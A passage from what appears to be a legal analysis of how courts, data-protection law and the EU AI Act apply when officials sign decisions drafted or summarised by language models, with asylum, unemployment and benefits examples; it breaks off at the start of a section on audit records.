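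An agency can volunteer evidence that a claimant would struggle to obtain. The officer in *Pintarich* testified that he had not read the letter, which helped his employer win. An officer who had signed a refusal without reading it would have a strong reason not to say so, and the claimant might never know to ask.

Evidence about an office as a whole may not be enough to prove an individual's claim. Suppose an audit shows that officers signed 200 of 1,000 drafts without reading them, but doesn't identify which. Each claimant can show a 20 percent chance that nobody considered her case. If she has to show that this probably happened, all 1,000 claimants lose, including the 200 whose drafts were signed unread.

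Claimants have a better chance if they attack the practice itself. In *KFC National Management Corp. v. NLRB* (1974), a US appeals court refused to enforce a labor board's order because members had left a decision to staff assistants, who voted for them under general authorizations. The court saw no evidence that the members normally reviewed those votes. The packer could make a similar argument if her agency had a written instruction to approve drafts in bulk.

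### The Canadian visa cases

The closest litigated example of a drafting tool is Chinook, which Canada's immigration department built to speed up visa decisions. Chinook is a spreadsheet-based program, not a language model. It shows officers information from many applications together and can generate standard wording for the notes that explain a refusal. The department maintains that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions. Much of what the public knows about it comes from evidence the government filed in *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), a challenge to a refused study permit.

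In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that the Chinook software had made the decision to refuse him. The Federal Court disagreed, because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made it. The judge was willing to accept that artificial intelligence had helped assemble the material, but thought that a court should still read the record and the decision and ask whether the decision was reasonable, whatever software the officer had used.

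This approach spares the court from settling what counts as artificial intelligence, and lets it set aside an unreasonable refusal even if a person wrote every word. But it gives the applicant no remedy if the officer adopted a reasonable draft without thinking. It may also work less well with a language model than with Chinook. Stock phrases can make a refusal look careless, but a model can mention the applicant's job, family and savings in every paragraph and give a court the impression that someone weighed them.

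### Laws on automated decisions

Some newer laws restrict decisions that a machine makes without a person. Their reach depends on how much human involvement is enough to exempt a decision, not on what the official was thinking.

Germany has the clearest rule for discretion. As Covilla explains, its administrative procedure law lets an agency fully automate a decision only if another law authorizes it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. The packer's penalty could not be fully automated under this rule. Critics object that the rule also bars automation where it could help an agency analyze complicated facts. Estonia considered a looser rule that would have let expert systems make discretionary decisions, with internal guidelines listing the alternatives available to the software. But the German bar covers only full automation, and an agency can say a decision is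 not fully automated if an officer signs it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An agency may still automate such a decision if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards. Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, so a purely formal signature should not be enough. An agency accused of automating a decision therefore has a strong defense if the officer read the record before deciding to keep the draft, but a weak one if the officer signed the draft without reading it.

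Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The act relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions but kept tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data, such as health or religion, which asylum files often contain. People subject to the automated decisions it allows must be able to get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

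The act does not say whether reading a draft without the source record counts as meaningful. Ministers can settle this by regulation for particular kinds of case. A useful regulation would require the officer to have access to the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to reach a different result. An officer who had all three could still adopt the model's default.

The best argument for bringing signed drafts under Article 22 comes from a German credit-scoring case. SCHUFA, a private agency, calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender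 "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the process in two.

A claimant could argue that a draft falls under the same rule. The officer receives a proposed outcome with reasons, which is more than the number the lender received. If officers nearly always adopt the outcome, they draw on the draft at least as strongly as the lender drew on the score. The draft would then be the automated decision, and the officer's signature would not take it outside Article 22.

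An agency could argue that its use of a model differs from the SCHUFA case in several ways. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, whereas officers may change many drafts. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organizations, and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A benefits agency, by contrast, holds the whole file and can give its own reasons. And if an officer decides the outcome before a model tidies up the officer's notes, the model has not produced the decision.

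The phrase "draws strongly" is also hard to apply to acceptance rates. Suppose officers sign 970 of 1,000 drafts without changing the outcome. If officers deciding similar files without drafts reach the same outcomes in 960, the drafts may have changed little. If they do so in only 700, the officers who receive drafts are relying on them heavily. An agency would have to test its officers without the tool to find out, and no general rule yet requires it to.

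If a claimant won this argument, the agency would have to show that a law authorized the automated decision and that she had safeguards, including the chance to have a person reconsider it. Her penalty might stay the same. A British court could take the SCHUFA ruling into account but would not have to follow it, because the ruling came after Britain left the EU.

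## Reasons, relevant facts and the duty to inquire

Even if the right officer decided her claim, the packer can still challenge the decision by arguing that the reasons in her letter are inadequate, that the officer overlooked an important fact, or that the agency adopted its drafting tool without finding out how well it worked. Language models will make inadequate reasons much rarer, but using one does little to excuse an officer who missed a fact or an agency that did not test its tool.

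### What reasons are for

An officer who has to explain in writing why the packer lacked good cause may discover while writing that the explanation doesn't work. The packer needs the explanation to know what to contest. If the officer didn't believe that she had asked for day work, she needs evidence from the colleague who heard her ask, but that won't help if the officer believed her and thought she gave up on childcare too soon. She would then need evidence about local childminders. A court that cannot remake the decision needs the reasons to test whether it was lawful. British judges have never recognized a general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and fairness often does too when the stakes are high.

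A model can write plausible reasons for almost any outcome the law allows. In one letter, the officer tells the packer that although she approached only one childminder, two weeks is enough because her employer gave her just ten days' notice of the night shifts. In another, the officer tells her that eight weeks is fair because she approached only one childminder and had five weeks on nights in which to find a second. Both letters use true facts, and a court would probably accept either. A person could always have written both, but a model can produce in seconds whichever one the officer asks for, so a good letter is now weaker evidence that anybody weighed the facts.

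Invented figures can illustrate how model-written letters weaken the review of reasons as a check on careless decisions. Officers decide 1,000 claims, giving 800 of them proper thought and 200 almost none. When they write their own letters, they give adequate reasons in 90 percent of the cases they thought about and 30 percent of the others. A court that set aside every inadequately reasoned decision would catch 140 of the 200 careless ones. If a model wrote all the letters, and 95 percent had adequate reasons whether or not the officer had thought about the case, the court would catch only 10.

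### When the explanation is not the ground

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue that generated reasons cannot reliably identify why a claimant won or lost. They imagine an agency that scores disability claims by the words in them and then has a chatbot explain the result. A claimant needs 100 points to qualify. Claimants who can walk lose 50 points, but only 25 if they need a walker and can walk only 300 feet.

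Anyone could explain that much, but a system trained on past cases might deduct 20 points from some of these claimants and 30 from others, with exceptions inside the exceptions, until no one could explain the total coherently. The chatbot would then write something that resembled the reasons people gave in similar cases, even though the decision was actually based on the scoring. Pasquale and Malgieri accept that better models might fabricate less and show less bias, but they argue that the gap between the explanation and the basis for the decision would remain.

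They also argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word. That premise has become harder to defend since 2024, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even a brilliant lawyer would be guessing if given only the claimant's file and score and told to justify the score.

The argument applies more strongly to some of the drafts that case officers sign than to others. If the officer decides first and gives the model notes, the notes contain the real grounds and anyone can compare them with the letter. If the officer reads a full draft and finds it convincing, its reasons become the officer's own, even though the model wrote them. The letter doesn't give the officer's own reasons when the officer signs without reading it or has a motive that it conceals. For example, an officer who dislikes people who quit their jobs can ask the model for a refusal and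 receive one that gives plausible reasons about childminders.

Pasquale and Malgieri also argue that writing can change the writer's mind, a point that bears more directly on casework. A judge who starts with a snap judgment and a hazy memory of the statute has to go back to the sources to write the opinion, and may reach a different result. A tool that drafts support for the judge's first view removes that chance to doubt it. They give no figures on how often writing an opinion changes a judge's decision.

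Their own proposal avoids generated reasons. An agency could use the scores to grant the most urgent claims quickly, without written justification, but never to refuse a plausible one. They cite a cohort of about 1.04 million American disability applicants, of whom 36 percent succeeded initially and 59 percent eventually. More than 200,000 people therefore probably waited for benefits they were due. Faster approval would have helped them, but the packer's officer would still have to give reasons for a refusal.

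### The objection from templates

Officials have long used stock paragraphs and written their reasons after making up their minds. Judges often reach a view at the hearing and write the judgment weeks later. Requiring a generated letter to mirror the officer's thoughts would hold it to a standard that few human letters meet. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose proposal Pasquale and Malgieri discuss, would ignore how the text was produced and let courts use a program's reasons if experts could not tell them from a capable judge's. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that the law keeps changing, so judges would have to keep retesting the program and might lose the time it saved.

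The objection is mostly right about the law. Courts ask whether reasons are adequate and seldom whether they match what the official was actually thinking. But it leaves out the effort that writing reasons after a decision used to require. An official who decides first and writes afterwards without a model still has to find an explanation that supports the decision, and sometimes can't. Stock phrases are also a sign that the official may not have engaged with the case, and readers lose that sign when a model tailors the prose.

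An agency could restore some of that effort by asking the officer to write just two sentences before the model drafts anything. These would name the fact that decided the case and explain why it outweighs the strongest fact on the other side.

### Holding an agency to its reasons

American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganization. The Commission relied on what it took to be judge-made rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not prohibit the purchases, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission could have given but had not. The Commission then reached the same result by relying on its own experience of reorganizations, and the Court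 upheld the new decision in 1947.

Under this rule, lawyers cannot defend a decision by coming up with better reasons in court. If a federal agency had refused the packer only because she never asked for day work, and that proved wrong, its lawyers could not defend the refusal by pointing to the childminders instead. British courts are also wary of reasons that an authority first gives after someone sues.

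*Chenery* gives claimants less protection when reasons take almost no effort to write. An agency can use a model to include every available ground in the first letter, so its lawyers will rarely need to add another in court. If the agency loses, it can produce new grounds the same day. Courts applying the rule also review the stated grounds without checking whether they were the real ones.

The Supreme Court examined whether an agency's stated reason was its real one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government claimed it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had first decided he wanted the question and then looked for a reason, and the Court sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived." But the challengers had internal emails and officials' testimony, which someone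 contesting a benefit penalty will almost never get.

The test for the reasons themselves comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. It acts arbitrarily if it

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignores an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
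- reaches a result too implausible to put down to expertise.

The government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers would detach. It never explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

A court compares the reasons with the record, so good prose can't fill a gap like that. If the packer named her colleague and the officer wrote that she had no witness, the explanation contradicts the evidence. The test is a much weaker check on a model's defaults, because a court would defer to the agency on whether two weeks or eight was fair. It applies to federal agencies, and state courts use their own rules for decisions such as Nevada's.

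Canada's leading case, *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), concerned a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. An official canceled his citizenship based on an analyst's report, and the Supreme Court examined that report to find the official's reasoning. Under *Vavilov*, the reasons must follow a rational chain of analysis and justify the result given the facts and the law. They must also address the person's central arguments, and the more the decision could harm someone, the more the official has to explain. The Court thought, as Pasquale and Malgieri do, that drafting reasons makes officials examine their own thinking.

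A language model is good at answering every argument it receives, but it cannot answer one that an earlier summary left out. If that argument was central, *Vavilov* gives the claimant a strong case for challenging the decision.

### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* applies British public law to the two Home Office tools that summarize asylum interviews and country information. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, signed it in February 2026, and the group published it in March. They wrote it for a client that campaigns against the tools, and they had access only to public information.

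According to the barristers, an asylum officer first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the claimant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution and fears being persecuted. The officer then applies a lower standard and asks whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant goes back. At both stages, the law requires the officer to consider all material facts, whether from the interview or from reports on the country.

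The duty to inquire requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before it decides. Lawyers call it the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case in which the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council to go ahead with reorganizing its schools. The barristers apply this duty to the department's decision to adopt the tools. In their view, the department had to measure how often each tool was inaccurate, assess whether the tools made asylum decisions worse, test them for bias and consider alternatives, and then keep monitoring all of this after the launch.

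The barristers found weaknesses on every count. The department published an inaccuracy rate for the pilot summaries without explaining what accuracy meant or what rate would be acceptable. It judged the search tool's accuracy by asking officers how confident they felt. It acknowledged that the summary pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups. The barristers also saw no sign that the department had considered a simpler tool, such as an index telling the officer which paragraphs of the transcript describe torture. An index could also miss a paragraph, but the officer would read the claimant's own words in the paragraphs it listed.

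Courts normally let a public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had done enough. The Home Office has a reasonable defence under this test because it ran pilots with comparison groups, so no judge could find that it made no inquiries. The barristers therefore need their further claim that the duty is "heightened" in asylum cases, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture and courts examine these decisions especially closely.

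Their best precedent may be *Bridges* (2020), which they cite on equality law. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty to check. When Open Rights Group asked about the data behind the asylum tools, the Home Office replied that it was the "proprietary information" of the companies that created it. However, the ruling in *Bridges* was based on a statutory duty to consider equality, so it would help more with an argument about bias than with one about missing facts.

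Later events have strengthened the argument about monitoring. After the launch, specialists checked a tiny share of the summaries and found a higher failure rate than in the pilot. Open Rights Group reported in October 2026 that the department had no plans for an independent audit. The barristers argue that once the department has such results, it must rationally consider them when deciding whether to use the tools. Continuing to use the tools without considering the results would be harder to defend than the original decision to adopt them.

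According to Alsherif and Deen, the department has also confirmed that it did not follow the principles of the government's AI Playbook. This is embarrassing but probably not unlawful in itself. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole legally binds the department, though they expect judges to consult it when deciding what was reasonable.

The opinion then turns from the department to the individual officer. British courts can set a decision aside for *process irrationality*, which means that the official reached it in an unreasonable way, for example by ignoring something relevant, even if a reasonable official could have reached the same result. The barristers argue that the officer has to consider the relevant facts, and that passing them through the tool is not enough. They see no problem if the officer uses the summary as an aid but properly considers all the original evidence.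 If the officer relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, the decision is at serious risk of being set aside.

This part of the opinion depends on what officers do. The barristers could find no clear guidance telling officers to consider the whole record. Two months later, Norris told Parliament that officers must read all the evidence. That rule helps the department defend the tools in general, but it also helps any claimant who can show that the officer broke it.

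The barristers did not rely on the rules against delegation and fettering because, on the facts they had, officers still exercised independent judgment. They added that actual practice could change this. The opinion therefore does not support the claim that software is deciding asylum cases. Open Rights Group's accompanying announcement, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, presented the opinion as opening the way to challenges by individual applicants. No court appears to have ruled on the opinion's arguments since.

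### A scar that the summary leaves out

The nearest thing to a test so far is the appeal of a Moroccan woman whose refusal cited a document that the judge called "AI hallucinated." She had described a forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse by a husband with criminal convictions. According to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*, the Home Office answered that a country note from July 2021 showed Morocco could protect women like her. The note did not exist, and her side did not have to prove that a model had invented it, because a ground for refusal that has no source fails regardless of how it was invented.

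An omission is harder to expose. Suppose a man tells his interviewer that guards held him for nine days and burned his forearm with a heated rod. He shows the scar, and the interviewer describes it for the recording. A doctor's letter in the file calls the scar "consistent with" his account. The interview summary says only that he "reports ill-treatment in detention." The refusal letter is courteous, cites the right law and discusses his hometown and his politics, but it rejects his account of detention because he has "provided nothing to support it."

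Most people in his position can appeal to a tribunal, where the judge can look at the scar without having to ask how the officer missed it. He would need judicial review if he had no right of appeal or wanted a court to rule on the tool itself. Challenging the quality of the reasons would probably fail because the letter is clear and covers the main issues, so he should argue that the officer left out relevant evidence.

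| What he might try to show | Where the evidence is | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The department knew about the scar | Interview transcript and recording, doctor's letter | Both sides |
| The officer overlooked it | Refusal letter, read beside the transcript | Both sides |
| The summary left it out | The summary | The department |
| The officer relied on the summary | Officer's notes, any log of the files opened | The department |
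| The department tested the tool badly | Pilot evaluation, impact assessments, prompt, results of later checks | Mostly the department |

The transcript, the doctor's letter and the refusal may be enough for his own case. It makes no legal difference whether the officer missed the scar because of a bad summary, tiredness or a lost page. The doctor's letter contradicts the words "nothing to support it", and he can prove that without knowing that the department used a model.

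He must also show that the scar mattered. Doctors who document torture use "consistent with" for an injury that could have happened as described but has many other possible causes, so the department could reply that he might have burned himself cooking. An English court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. But the officer rejected his account for lack of support, and the scar gave it some. The low standard for future risk also makes it difficult to argue that the scar could not have changed the decision.

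A blander letter, such as one saying "I have considered your account of ill-treatment but do not find it credible," would hurt his case more, because nothing in it would contradict the transcript. Courts usually presume that an official read the file, and reasons need not mention every document. But in asylum cases, judges expect the reasoning to show that the officer properly considered every point in the claimant's favor, which helps him. If the officer then testified that they had read about the scar and thought it unimportant, the court would have to decide whether to accept a reason that was not in the letter.

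A challenge to the tool itself needs the documents in the last row of the table, and few of them are public. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt and, as Open Rights Group found, has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. Illingworth wrote his own version of the prompt and ran it a hundred times to show how the summaries change. An experiment like that can show a judge that the tool might omit a scar on one run and include it on the next, but this man needs the summary itself to show what his officer saw. Once judicial review begins, the department owes the court a duty of candor, which should oblige it to produce the summary if it is relevant and somebody kept it.

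## Notice, correction and appeal

The man with the scar could get the summary of his interview once he had started a court case, but only if he knew to ask for it. A claimant who learns earlier that an official is using a model can point out the model's mistakes while the official can still correct them.

Suppose a woman names a witness who can support her account, but the model leaves the witness out and the official rejects the account as unsupported. In the British case, she is seeking asylum and the witness is a neighbor who saw police take her away. In the Nevada and EU cases, she is the packer and the witness is the colleague who heard her ask for day work. The table shows her position in each case in December 2026.

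| | British asylum claim | Nevada unemployment appeal | EU benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she learn that the official used a model? | No | Unclear; lawmakers are drafting a bill on transparency | Perhaps not until December 2027, or even August 2030 |
| Can she see what the model wrote? | Only if she requests her data and the department claims no exemption | Only what remains in the signed ruling | She can request the facts about her, but perhaps not the legal argument |
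| Can she correct it before the decision? | No | No | Only if the authority shows it to her |
| Can somebody decide her case afresh? | Usually, a tribunal | Possibly a review board, but not a court | It depends on the country |

### A British asylum claim

The Home Office decided before the full rollout not to tell claimants about the interview summaries. In a freedom of information reply quoted by the barristers advising Open Rights Group, it called the summary "an additional aide" that does not remove the need for officers to review the full transcript. This argument has some merit, because officials have never had to tell claimants about their own notes or a colleague's advice.

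But the explanation holds only if officers do review the full transcript. The barristers found "no sensible justification" for not telling claimants, and noted that government guidance from 2024 told civil servants to say where they had used output from such tools.

They argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that officials are using a language model and how, and to see its summary. If the department showed a claimant the summary before deciding, she or her lawyer could correct it, and outsiders could learn how often summaries miss important facts. In one precedent they cite, *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service had given a drug company only a read-only copy of the spreadsheet it used to model costs, and the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required a working copy. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to a language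 model's summary.

The barristers also rely on data protection law, under which people can get a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. The Home Office can withhold it if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how giving someone a summary of their own interview would do that. The right to correction also covers incomplete data, so she could ask the department to add the neighbor. But she would have to know about the summary first, and a correction made after the refusal doesn't reverse it.

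Showing every claimant the summary would take time, and many would need an interpreter to check it. The department could reduce the delay by sending the summary with the interview transcript, so claimants could check both at once.

Someone who suspects that officials used a model may wait a long time for an answer. Thomas Elsbury noticed that rejection letters from HMRC, the British tax authority, had suspiciously similar wording (Craggs, 2025, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*). In December 2023 he asked HMRC about its use of language models. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it. It later refused to confirm or deny any use. In 2025, a tribunal ordered HMRC to answer, more than a year and a half after his request, whereas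 people usually have only days or weeks to appeal a refusal.

### A Nevada unemployment appeal

In Nevada the model is used later, after an agency employee has refused the packer's claim and a referee has heard the packer and her colleague on appeal. That hearing is her appeal on the merits, so the model is used at the stage that should correct earlier mistakes.

She can answer her employer's evidence at the hearing, but the ruling is drafted afterwards, so like the livestock agents in the *Morgan* case, she first sees the findings when the decision arrives. She was at the hearing, so she will notice if the ruling omits her colleague's testimony. But she may not know that a model wrote the passage, and so may not think to ask whether the referee went back to the recording.

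In Nevada, a claimant can appeal a referee's ruling to the Board of Review, which can change the ruling on the existing evidence or take more. She can then go to court, but *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, in Fordham IPLJ, points out that a Nevada district court may not substitute its judgment for the referee's. Suppose the draft stated that she never asked for day work, the referee signed it and the board left it alone. If her employer's testimony supported that finding, the court would have to accept it even if the judge believed her. To win, she would need to show a legal error or a finding with no real evidence behind it.

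### A benefits claim in the EU

Two rules in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would help her. An authority that uses a "high-risk" system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is doing so. Under Article 86, she could also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

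The packer could learn from an explanation that the tool proposed eight weeks and the officer kept the figure. No other rule discussed so far would reliably give her that information. BEUC, the consumer group that pressed for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair decision without knowing the reasons for it. But Article 86 does not entitle her to the draft or to a new decision.

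Both rights depend on whether the tool counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples from benefits work:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to pay unemployment benefit, how much and for how long | Yes, even though an officer decides |
| Answers an officer's legal questions about a particular claim | Yes |
| Summarizes medical reports for an officer | No, if the officer must review the relevant information in the reports |
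| Summarizes a conversation with a claimant | No, if the officer was present and can check the summary |

The packer would therefore have a right to notice and an explanation if the tool recommended eight weeks, but probably not if it only summarized her interview and left out her colleague. The exemption for summaries rests on the same assumption the Home Office makes, that the officer will go back to the original. A rule requiring officers to do so could be enough to exempt the tool, even if they don't follow the rule. This could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not final.

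### When the EU rights begin

Almost all these rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the delay law in July. The rules that classify benefits tools as high-risk, and the duty to tell people about these tools, now apply from December 2, 2027.

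Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new law did not change its start date. The general start date is still August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so on paper the right to an explanation already exists. The packer could argue that Article 86 refers to a list of uses in an annex and that her agency's tool is on it. The agency could reply that no tool on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. No court appears to have settled the question.

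A high-risk system already in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the act unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An agency that launched a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it had to tell anyone. The exemption also covers later copies of the same product if the design stays the same, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Replacing the language model inside a tool can bring new defaults, so it will matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change.

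The act also has a labeling rule for generated text. Since December 2, 2026, companies whose text generators were already on the market have had to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The packer would learn nothing from that mark when she opened a printed letter.

### Asking for the data

She can request her personal data under the GDPR without waiting for the AI Act. The summary of her interview consists largely of facts about her, so she has a good claim to see them. Her claim to see the draft's legal argument is less certain. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that facts about an applicant in an official's internal note were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. On that reasoning, she might learn that the summary omitted her colleague but not why the draft treated one call to a childminder as too little.

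*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) goes further for automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the customer can see.

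An agency could give that kind of explanation for a language model by running a counterfactual test. Suppose the tool proposes eight weeks in 16 of 20 runs on the packer's real file, but in only 5 of 20 when the file is changed to say that she rang four childminders instead of one. She would learn that the number of calls probably mattered a lot. The test would show how the tool responds to that fact, but not what the officer thought of it.

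However, the *Dun & Bradstreet* right applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, and an officer's meaningful involvement takes a decision outside that article. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, thinks Article 86 of the AI Act has limited practical value, partly because the court has interpreted Article 22 so broadly. This argument is persuasive for credit scores but less so for drafts. An officer who reads the file and then keeps the eight weeks proposed in the draft has probably made a decision outside Article 22 but still "on the basis of" the tool's output. Article 86 therefore covers a case that the GDPR may not.

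### What an appeal can repair

Evidence about the scar and the asylum claimant's neighbor can still count in a merits appeal, even if the judge never sees the summary. This is the best answer to worries about secret summaries, provided the tribunal goes back to the source record rather than relying on the refusal letter's account of it.

Appeal works less well when the model has supplied a default figure. If a tribunal starts from the agency's eight weeks and asks whether there is a good reason to change that figure, the model's number survives the appeal. To remove its influence, the tribunal would have to choose a number before looking at the agency's, or use a published scale.

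In some countries, whether anyone reconsiders a discretionary choice depends on the stage of the challenge. In Germany, a person who objects to a benefits decision first gets an internal review, in which the authority can consider whether its choice was sensible as well as lawful. If she then goes to court, the judge can establish the facts independently but can only check the choice for legal error. The internal review is therefore her best chance of removing a model's default, but the reviewer may use the same tool as the first officer. An authority could avoid this by giving its reviewers the record without the draft.

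### How many people appeal

A tribunal can correct only the cases that people bring to it. This limits the right to appeal, which officials often cite as the safeguard against a bad draft. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people. If 40 appeal and the tribunal corrects 80 percent of those refusals, 32 people get the right result and 68 do not.

Appeal rates vary widely. British ministers told Parliament in 2019 that claimants had appealed about 10 percent of decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and that tribunals had overturned about 5 percent of all decisions. Both percentages include decisions that gave claimants everything they wanted, so the appeal rate among disappointed claimants was higher. American disability applicants seem more persistent. In the cohort that Pasquale and Malgieri cite, about 36 percent of those initially refused won later, so at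 least that many must have pursued their claims after the refusal.

These figures suggest that appeals catch many wrong refusals when a long-term income is at stake. They are much weaker evidence about whether appeals catch small shifts in lawful choices. If drafts raise the packer's penalty from five weeks to six, an appeal over the extra week could recover at most one week's benefit. With a weekly benefit of $400 and a one-in-three chance of winning, that appeal is worth about $133 to her, before she counts the time it takes. She also has no way to know that the average penalty has gone up. Almost nobody would appeal, and the agency could take the lack of appeals as a sign that the drafts were fair.

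Claimants also have no reason to appeal when a draft is too generous. An employer in Nevada can contest a benefit award, but no private party opposes an asylum claim, so asylum appeals mostly reveal mistakes that hurt claimants.

The cost of extra appeals can also cancel what the drafting tool saves. The barristers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If an officer's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes saved per case in the Home Office's pilot are worth £11.50. One extra appeal in about every 350 cases would then cancel the saving, though the Home Office might not notice, because another department pays for the tribunals.

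### When the tribunal uses a model

Appeal bodies have begun to use models themselves. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall said he had used AI to produce his decision. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. Eleven taxpayers disputing about £15 million in capital gains tax wanted HMRC to hand over more documents. The judge granted part of their request.

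The headline overstates his use of AI. He used Microsoft's Copilot mainly to summarize the documents, checked that the summaries were accurate, and did no legal research with it. He wrote that weighing the arguments and framing the order had been "entirely mine." He said the case was suitable because both sides had set out their positions in writing and he didn't have to hear witnesses or judge anyone's honesty.

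The packer's appeal is a poor candidate by those criteria because it depends on whether she or her employer is telling the truth. Asylum appeals often depend on the same kind of judgment. Nevada's tool proposes a whole ruling after live testimony, so it goes further than Judge McNall did, and in a less suitable setting.

The judge's disclosure was voluntary because, as he noted, judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. He made it when he issued the decision, by which time the parties could still apply for permission to appeal but could no longer correct a summary. Open Rights Group's barristers accept that a busy judge could use summaries to manage a large case, partly because the parties can correct misunderstandings at a hearing. The taxpayers and HMRC had agreed not to have a hearing, so they could guard against misunderstandings only through their written arguments.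 The judge could have let them correct the summaries by sending these to both sides and allowing a few days for objections.

The risk grows if an agency and its tribunal use the same model, because an appeal that looks independent may repeat the original omission. Suppose 100 people appeal after the model's summary left out their witness. A judge who reads the whole record might find the witness in 90 of those cases. If the judge instead relies on a new summary, and the model omits the witness again in 60 cases, the judge can find the witness in at most 40.

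### Appeals written with AI

Claimants also use language models, though no tribunal appears to publish how many do. The cases that reach the news are mostly the ones that go wrong. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* reports that a Mr. Gunnarsson, representing himself against HMRC, cited three decisions that did not exist. He dropped them after HMRC pointed this out, and admitted at the hearing that he had used AI. Professional representatives make similar mistakes. According to the law firm CMS, a Mr. Elden's representatives relied on five cases that AI had summarized wrongly or misleadingly, and nobody had checked the summaries properly.

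Invented precedents waste a tribunal's time and can damage an honest appellant's credibility. But most benefit appeals depend more on facts than on precedents, and a model could help the packer a great deal with the facts. She could give it her interview transcript and the refusal letter and ask which of her points are missing from the letter. If the model names her colleague, she can check that against the transcript within a minute. A claimant who could never have afforded a lawyer might find the omission that lost her the case, provided she has the transcript and a private way to process it.

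Easier appeals would also bring in people who now give up, including some with only a week or two of benefit at stake. That would make appeals a better check on drafting tools, but it would also lengthen the queue. Tribunals are already officially encouraged to use software to deal with queues. In a 2024 practice direction, the head of the UK tribunals told them to make "full use" of tools that help produce decisions swiftly.

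## Records and audits that can show whether decisions have shifted

An agency can find out whether its decisions have shifted only by comparing many cases, and it can do that only if it kept the right records from the start. A tribunal sees cases one at a time, however many people appeal. If the packer loses eight weeks of benefit, her file won't show whether her agency's officers have always imposed about eight weeks or imposed five until they began reading drafts written by a language model.

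### What an agency has to keep

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
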